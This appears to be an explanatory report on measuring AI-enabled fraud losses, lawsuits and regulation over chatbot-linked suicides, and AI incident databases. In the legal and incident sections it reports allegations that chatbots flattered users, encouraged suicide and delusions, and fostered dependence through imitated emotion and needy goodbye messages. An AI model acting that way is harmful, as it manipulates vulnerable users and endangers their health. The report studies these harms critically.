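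When a victim is sure they heard a relative's voice, the scammers may have cloned it with AI, but nobody can confirm this without a recording of the call. Scammers were phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before they could clone a voice. It often worked, because a sobbing stranger on a bad line can sound a lot like a relative. So a victim's certainty about the voice is weak evidence that the scammers used AI.

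Listening tests show that voice clones can be convincing. In a 2025 study in *PLOS One*, Nadine Lavan and colleagues played people real and AI-generated voices. The listeners took 58% of the cloned voices for human, but only 62% of the real ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. In another 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

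The listeners in these tests heard strangers' voices. A mother knows her daughter's voice much better and might notice something wrong with a fake. But the listeners were calm and knew that some of the voices might be fake, whereas Brightwell thought her daughter was in trouble. The tests can't show which difference matters more.

The reported losses from such calls are small. Victims told the FBI they lost just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in an emergency. If each lost as much as Brightwell did, there were fewer than 400 of them. Many victims presumably never report the crime, but voice cloning still seems to account for far less money than its publicity suggests.

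### Getting the money

AI seems to make the least difference to the last stage of a scam, collecting the money. A scammer still needs a bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a courier, and a way to launder the proceeds. The insiders in the study by Gressel and colleagues said ready-made fake investment websites were cheap and easy to buy, so AI can't save scammers much there either.

Some of the most costly scams depend on people showing up in person. In 2025 the FBI received only about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collected gold or cash, but the reported losses totaled $311.8 million. That is more than a third of the losses reported in all complaints that mentioned AI.

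Scammers' capacity to launder money limits how much they can gain from cheaper messages. If a group can write ten times as many emails but can launder only a little more money, its profits won't rise tenfold.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. Its report on 2025 is the first with a section on AI. Of 1,008,597 complaints that year, 22,364 (2.2%) carried the label "AI Related". Reported losses in those complaints were $893.3 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. More than two thirds of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud.

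| Type of crime | All losses, in millions | Losses in complaints that mention AI, in millions | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 | $632.0 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 | $30.3 | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135 | $19.5 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 | $19.0 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 | $7.1 | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 | $12.6 | 3.5% |
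| All reported crime | $20,877 | $893.3 | 4.3% |

(The table leaves out smaller categories, and the FBI gives no crime type for about $95 million of the AI-related losses.)

The FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime, so it may count some romance-baiting scams as investment fraud. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. AI-related losses from this crime were only slightly larger than what Arup lost in a single fraud. Another case of that size would have nearly doubled the total, so the total could easily jump from one year to the next.

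Fortune gives a different total for 2025, a record $15.9 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI equal 5.6% of that sum, but this isn't a true share, because the two agencies collect reports separately and count different things. The FBI's total includes ransomware and data breaches, for instance. Losses from complaints that mention AI equal roughly a twentieth of either agency's total.

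Investment fraud complaints that mention AI reported an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for the others. The difference could be because AI makes these scams more lucrative, or because people who lost more investigate more thoroughly and write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

### Neither a floor nor a ceiling

The trade publication SecureWorld (2026) considers the $893 million a minimum. The true total is probably much higher, because most victims never complain to the FBI, and those who do may not know that the scammer used AI, especially if the scammer only used ChatGPT to correct grammar.

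The FBI says that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. The comparison doesn't demonstrate this, because the gap would be the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The interviews from the compounds are much better evidence that victims overlook the use of AI.

In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, victims or their relatives thought that 12% of the scams they described from 2025 involved AI or a deepfake. That is more than five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI, probably in part because Gallup asked about it directly. But only 472 people described a scam, so the 12% is based on fewer than 60 cases, and Gallup warns that AI may be hard for victims to detect.

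AI came up in 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over, compared with 2.4% of other complaints. Older people may be less likely to recognise AI or mention it, or scammers may use it on them less often.

Other errors make the $893 million too high. The FBI's label means only that a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". In January 2024, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned the public that some investment scams promise profits from an AI trading program. A victim of such a scam would naturally mention AI, even if the program didn't exist and the scammer wrote every message by hand. Other victims may blame AI because they can't believe that an ordinary person fooled them.

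Even when a scammer did use AI, the victim might have lost the money anyway. Romance-baiting was already a huge business before ChatGPT, and a lonely victim might have trusted a message with a few spelling mistakes. The loss that AI caused is therefore:

loss in scams that used AI × share of that loss that would not have happened without it

Nobody knows how much money scammers took using AI, or how much of it they would have taken anyway. Suppose that scammers really used AI in half of the FBI's $893 million, and in another $3 billion of losses that victims either didn't report or didn't connect with AI. If victims would have kept a tenth of this money without AI, then AI caused losses of about $345 million, well below the FBI's figure. If scammers instead used AI in $30 billion of losses, and victims would have kept a fifth of that without AI, then AI caused losses of $6 billion. The available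 evidence doesn't rule out either possibility.

The $893 million is easier to defend as a minimum for all losses in scams that used AI, including scams that would have worked without it. The fake trading programs would have to make up a large share of the complaints to outweigh the losses that victims didn't report or didn't realize involved AI. But SecureWorld's headline calls the figure "AI-enabled fraud", which makes it easy to mistake for the losses that AI caused.

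### Scaling the figure up

Estimates of Americans' total scam losses also vary widely. Gallup estimated about $68 billion for 2025 by multiplying the adult population by the share of adults who said they had lost money to a scam that year (5.8%) and by the average loss ($4,371). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. Fortune reported that the FTC's estimate for 2024 was close to $200 billion.

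The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures. The group seems to have scaled up the AI figure in the same way as the total, so the $6.3 billion adds no new information about AI-enabled fraud.

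Multiplying by seven probably overstates the money lost, because people report large losses more often than small ones. In Gallup's survey, people reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but only 3% of those with losses under $125 and 20% of those with losses of $2,000 or more. The average loss in FBI complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, so victims may well report these losses more often than most.

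In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help push fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The forecast covers all fraud, although people sometimes quote it as the cost of AI fraud. At a steady rate of growth, losses would have reached about $22 billion in 2025, close to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion. But the match doesn't show that AI was responsible, because losses could have risen this fast for other reasons, such as the spread of cryptocurrency.

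Scammers' own records would show what they gain from AI far more directly than asking victims whether they noticed it. The documents that reached AP and FRONTLINE included hundreds of pages of Simon's conversations with Emily. If investigators seized similar records from several compounds, researchers could compare how much money each worker brought in before and after starting to use ChatGPT. They would have to account for workers improving with practice and for managers giving new tools to their best workers first.

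## What have courts and governments done?

No court seems to have reached a verdict yet on whether a chatbot caused a death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most claims in one such case go ahead, but the companies settled before trial. Dozens more suits are pending in California, and at least nine American states have sued OpenAI. Scamming someone with a cloned voice is already fraud, so the new legal questions are mostly about when a company is legally responsible for harm to its own users.

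### Product, service or speech?

The most detailed response from a court or government so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and Character Technologies and Google asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the order doesn't establish what happened to Sewell.

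Makers of products generally face strict liability, so if a chatbot is a product, a family has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the chatbot is a service, the family has to prove carelessness too. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News.

Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, but Conway found that an app's design can be one. She cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages or its characters' stuttering like nervous people.

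This distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy. A model flatters people because of how its developers trained it, which sounds like a design choice, but the flattery consists entirely of words.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the whole suit. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character Technologies comparing the suit to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games". By this reasoning, people have a right to read a sad novel, and a court would restrict that right if it made the novelist pay damages for a reader's suicide.

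Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The companies had listed similar media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human still makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI.

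FIRE, an American free speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The objection has some force, since people read chatbots' replies as ideas and arguments. But even if the replies are speech, companies might still be liable. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence.

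Other judges don't have to follow Conway. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". In California, OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law applies less clearly to a chatbot, which writes its own replies.

### What must a developer foresee?

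A company is liable for negligence only if it owed people a duty of care. Under Florida law, anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it or protect people from it. A company can have this duty without foreseeing a particular boy's death.

Garcia first argued that Character Technologies had a duty because it controlled an app aimed at children, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. Courts have found a duty to prevent suicide where a hospital has a patient in its custody, but an app doesn't confine its users. Garcia also argued that the company had a duty because the risk was foreseeable. She alleged that Google's own researchers had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and Conway found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

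Companies will find it harder to claim surprise in later cases. OpenAI can hardly argue that it didn't expect suicidal people to use ChatGPT after October 2025, when it published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Adam Raine died six months before that, so his parents need to show what the company already knew when he died.

OpenAI also faces suits over violence to others, including two mass shootings. One was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the company allegedly failed to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The other was at Florida State University, where OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

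### How does a court decide what caused a death?

In California, a family has to show that the product was a substantial factor in the death. This means that it contributed more than trivially, even if it wasn't the main cause. A product usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the person would have died anyway.

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts usually divide this into two questions: whether the product can cause this kind of harm at all, and whether it did so in this case. Expert witnesses testify on both, and the judge can exclude experts whose methods are unreliable. Some American courts look for studies in which the product at least doubled the risk, for a simple reason. Let *R* be the risk among users divided by the risk among similar people who don't use the product. The share of users' cases that the product caused is then roughly:

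(*R* − 1) / *R*

If chatbots doubled their users' risk of suicide, they would cause about half of the suicides among users, which is the borderline for "more likely than not". If they raised the risk by a fifth, they would cause only 17% of those suicides, and a family relying on statistics alone would lose in court, even though chatbots would be causing many deaths.

No study has measured *R* for chatbots and suicide, so the families' experts will have to rely mainly on the logs and the person's history. That history can be ambiguous. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell's parents had taken him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, unaware that he was using Character.AI. A company could use this to argue that he was already ill, while his mother could argue that the app was making him ill and the therapist missed the cause.

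A claim that the company failed to warn people needs a different causal link. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway found this enough for the claim to go ahead, but a jury would have had to decide whether it was true.

### One settlement and 33 pending suits

Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case before it reached a jury, along with four suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The terms weren't immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

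A company may settle because it expects to lose or wants to avoid years of legal fees and bad publicity, so the settlement isn't evidence either way on whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death. It also didn't resolve the question about speech that Conway had left open.

Most of the suits against OpenAI are now grouped in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. In February 2026 a judge there granted a request to coordinate 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of them are about deaths, as the list in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) includes the suit by Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept believing what it told him.

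Coordination lets one judge, Ethan Schulman, oversee the exchange of evidence and decide shared legal questions once, but each family still has to prove what happened in its own case. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits. According to Focal News, a central question in the suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Schulman doesn't seem to have ruled on that question or set a public trial date.

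The few other rulings against OpenAI have been narrow. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had pointed to the separate state-court suit over the same deaths, but Seeborg found that the state case wouldn't resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He didn't decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

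### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The state accuses them of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful, and its claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. It is seeking civil penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

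On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They seek penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

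OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that under-18s need a parent's permission. It also wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI launched its teen mode. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

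The eight suits are less evidence than their number suggests, because the states share lawyers and large passages of their complaints are identical. Iowa's petition also cites allegations from parents' private suits, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), so some of the same claims appear in both.

The states may still have an easier task than the families. To win on deception, they mainly need to show that OpenAI misled people about safety, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so a win wouldn't establish whether it did.

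In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

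Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena for testimony is not a finding that a company broke the law.

### Three laws already in force

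| Law | Applies since | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a person | The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
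| Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act | 2 February 2025 | Don't use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Regulators can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two state laws cover chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user, which might include ChatGPT as well as companion apps. Neither law specifies how often a safeguard must work. A company could meet much of the suicide requirement by showing a crisis line, as ChatGPT did for Sophie Rottenberg. California's extra protections for minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, so a company with poor age checks has fewer duties than one with good ones.

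The European ban applies even if nobody has been hurt, as long as significant harm is reasonably likely. It also forbids exploiting people's vulnerability due to age or disability. The needy messages that some companion apps send when users say goodbye are probably manipulative in this sense, but a regulator would need evidence that they are likely to cause significant harm, such as serious dependence, and there is little so far.

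### What evidence will become public?

In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's internal records on sycophancy, how it keeps users engaged and how ChatGPT treats minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating. Such records could show whether staff had warned that the model encouraged suicidal users and what managers did about it, but they would be weaker evidence of how ChatGPT affected users.

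Much of this material may stay secret. Investigators usually keep subpoenaed records confidential unless they go to court, and judges often seal trade secrets and private chats.

California's law will require companies to disclose data without being sued. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Because the data will count referrals rather than suicidal people, a rise or fall will be as hard to interpret as a change in OpenAI's own estimate. The law doesn't require companies to find out what happened to the people they referred.

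## Are these harms growing, or only reported more often?

Reports of harm from generative AI are growing, but so is the number of people who use it. Public records can't show whether the average user is at greater risk than a year or two ago. The best available estimate, which covers poor replies to suicidal users, suggests that the risk per conversation fell in 2025. For most of the other harms, nobody has the figures to make even a rough estimate.

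### Who keeps the records?

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an entry needs neither proof of cause nor an actual injury. Most submissions are news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions. The editors group reports on the same event into one incident, as with the six reports on the death of Mathias Habib on the database's *Large language model developers* page.

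The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and doesn't take submissions yet, though it plans to. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. To catch duplicates, software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and another model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them. But the monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A lawsuit filed months after a death could therefore add a second entry for the same death.

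This helps explain why the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is so much larger than the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards in the monitor and 1,460 incidents in the database. The monitor's total can also fall, as it did from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 17,048 about two days later. The OECD gave no reason, but merging duplicates might explain the drop.

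The third record, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, isn't an independent count. It takes entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). Severity is hard even for people to judge. In a pilot described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.31. Several models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low bar.

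### What the counts show

| Record | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all incidents | 233 | 362 |
| AI Incident Database, chatbots and self-harm | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, chatbots and self-harm in the US | 8 | 77 |
| The same, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The first row comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by RockCyber, and the others from Mengesha and colleagues. TechRound gives a different total for 2025 of 346 incidents, including 179 that involved deepfakes. The two totals may have been counted on different dates, since Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps revising its figures for past years.

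The OECD entries on chatbots and self-harm rose almost tenfold, but the individual cases behind them rose only from one to three. Most of the other entries were repeated coverage or general articles about how chatbots behave. Of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database, six describe individuals, three describe safety tests in which a chatbot gave bad replies, and three describe broader patterns. One of those last three is based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. When the researchers' software counted instances of harm instead of entries, the 2025 total was at least 10,014, nearly all from two of the entries on broader patterns.

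There are no comparable yearly counts for all the harms, but the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, has sorted recent entries by theme. His *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026, including 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence, and 11 on chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. He warns against treating these counts as measures of how often the harms occur. Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because he noticed reports about its election and searched for earlier ones. At least eight of the 11 chatbot entries concern events from 2025 or earlier.

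### Four reasons for a rising count

A count of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = users × harms per user × share of harms that someone reports

A count of reported harms can rise because each user faces a greater risk, there are more users, or journalists and families pay more attention. It can also rise because the people keeping the count start including things they used to leave out.

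Reports of harm can increase simply because more people use a chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), and OpenAI put the figure at more than one billion in September 2026. If nothing else changed, 100 reports a month would become about 125, or 150 with the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI has also claimed. If reports rose only to 110 while users rose by a quarter, the risk per user would have fallen by 12%, although news coverage would still describe an increase.

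The number of users may also understate how much exposure has grown. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. If the risk depends on how much people use ChatGPT, it could grow faster than the number of users. But many of the users in October 2025 had already been using ChatGPT for more than six months, so adding 50% to the total would be wrong.

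Attention to these harms can change quickly, for instance when a lawsuit prompts other families to check chat logs. ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, while incident databases lean towards dramatic events reported in English, so they may miss a growing share of the harm. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more articles about AI companies' profits.

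Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident or a hazard. The OECD's monitor classed a United Nations official's warning about AI as a hazard. It classed Iowa's plan for spending money from a settlement with Meta as an incident, because social media platforms use AI to recommend posts. Both fit the OECD's broad definitions, but neither is a new injury. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, so differences between counts before and after that date may partly reflect the change.

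The number of reported harms can rise even if the risk to each user stays the same. If the number of users rises by 25%, the share of harms reported rises by 50%, and a wider definition of harm adds 20% more cases, these increases multiply to make the number of reported harms 2.25 times as high.

### An attempt to separate use from risk

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm when Americans bring it up. They used web traffic and ChatGPT's user numbers to estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied the number of users by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's tests.

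By this method, relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number with a poor reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a poor reply fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use had risen while risk per conversation had not, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining 32% covered inconclusive results.

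The estimated number of conversations with a poor reply fell sharply after July 2025, which the yearly totals don't show. The researchers assumed that 60% of replies were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On those assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week had a poor reply in January 2024, and about 29,000 did in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users. If they are right, the yearly total rose in 2025 mainly because of the first seven months.

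The direction of the change is more believable than the numbers. OpenAI measured poor replies in conversations it had chosen because they were difficult, so 4 million is probably far too high. The researchers also assumed that the 0.15% applied in both years and to every company's chatbots, including companion apps. But Transluce also found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. Neither result shows how many people were harmed.

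### Which harms have a usable series?

Incident counts can show a trend in risk only if incidents are defined the same way throughout and the amount of use is known. Robotaxi data come close to meeting both conditions. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles.

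Nothing as good exists for the harms linked to generative AI.

| Harm | Best available figures | Stable definition? | Denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | No series of deaths linked to chatbots | No | No |
| Delusions | Dates of the Vanderbilt cases | Partly, because clinicians became more aware | Patients treated, not chatbot users |
| Emotional reliance | OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 | Only one estimate | Weekly users |
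| Political deception | US adverts with AI material, 2024 and 2026 | Partly, because AI is hard to detect | No count of the voters who saw them |
| Fraud | FBI complaints that mention AI | Only one year, 2025 | All complaints, not all attempted scams |

Trends in fraud are especially difficult to measure because failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell whether deepfake scams had become more harmful per attempt. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using everyone a scammer might call as the denominator, instead of the people scammers targeted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, but a share can grow just because reporters lose interest in other kinds of incidents.

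### What would a better system record?

Death certificates record the medical cause of death and whether it was a suicide, but they have no standard code for chatbot use. In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System adds details from coroners and police, such as a recent breakup or job loss. It could add a question about chatbots, with separate answers for "no" and "not known", but investigators would need access to the person's phone or account. Even with complete records, researchers would need a comparison group of similar living people.

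Drug safety reporting is another model. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them, and regulators look for patterns in the reports. A similar system for chatbots could record the following.

| Information | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| App, model version and date | Could link a cluster of reports to one update |
| Hours of use and length of conversations | Could show whether worse outcomes go with heavier use |
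| Earlier illness, medication, drug use and sleep | Could point to other causes |
| Whether symptoms or heavy use came first | Could show that the use was a symptom |
| What happened when use stopped or resumed | Could strengthen or weaken the suspicion |
| Relevant messages, with consent | Would show what the chatbot wrote |

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare the mix of reports:

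reporting ratio = share of reports about one product that mention a harm ÷ share for all other products

Suppose 30 of 600 reports about one chatbot mention delusions (5%), compared with 40 of 2,000 reports about other chatbots (2%). That 2.5-fold difference would be a good reason to investigate the chatbot, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot makes delusions 2.5 times as likely, because a famous lawsuit might have prompted its users to report them.

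Existing reporting duties are much narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but no one has to combine or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI and, from 2027, New York's apply to only a handful of developers. They mainly cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so they presumably don't require developers to report a single suicide.

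### The case against it

The amount of work involved depends mostly on what triggers a report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If companies had to spend ten minutes reviewing each one, they would need 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers. Collecting reports only of suspected injuries would take far less work, but it would miss people who never connect their illness with a chatbot.

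False attribution is a more serious problem. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, about 71,000 of its October 2025 users would die by suicide in a year. If one in 20 of their families filed a report, there would be about 3,500 reports a year, and some newspapers would probably call them deaths caused by ChatGPT. Campaigners have misused unverified reports of deaths after vaccination in the same way. A company that made reporting easy would also receive more reports, and so look more dangerous, than one that made the form hard to find.

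These are better arguments against publishing raw totals than against collecting reports. Regulators could use the reports to decide which models and features to investigate, and use surveys or linked health records to estimate rates.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Chat logs can contain details of a person's medical history and sex life, as well as complaints about relatives who never agreed to appear in a government file. As with automatic alerts, some users might also confide less. Leaving out the messages would protect privacy better, but reviewers would have to rely on the family's or the company's account of what the chatbot wrote, and the two sides often disagree about that.
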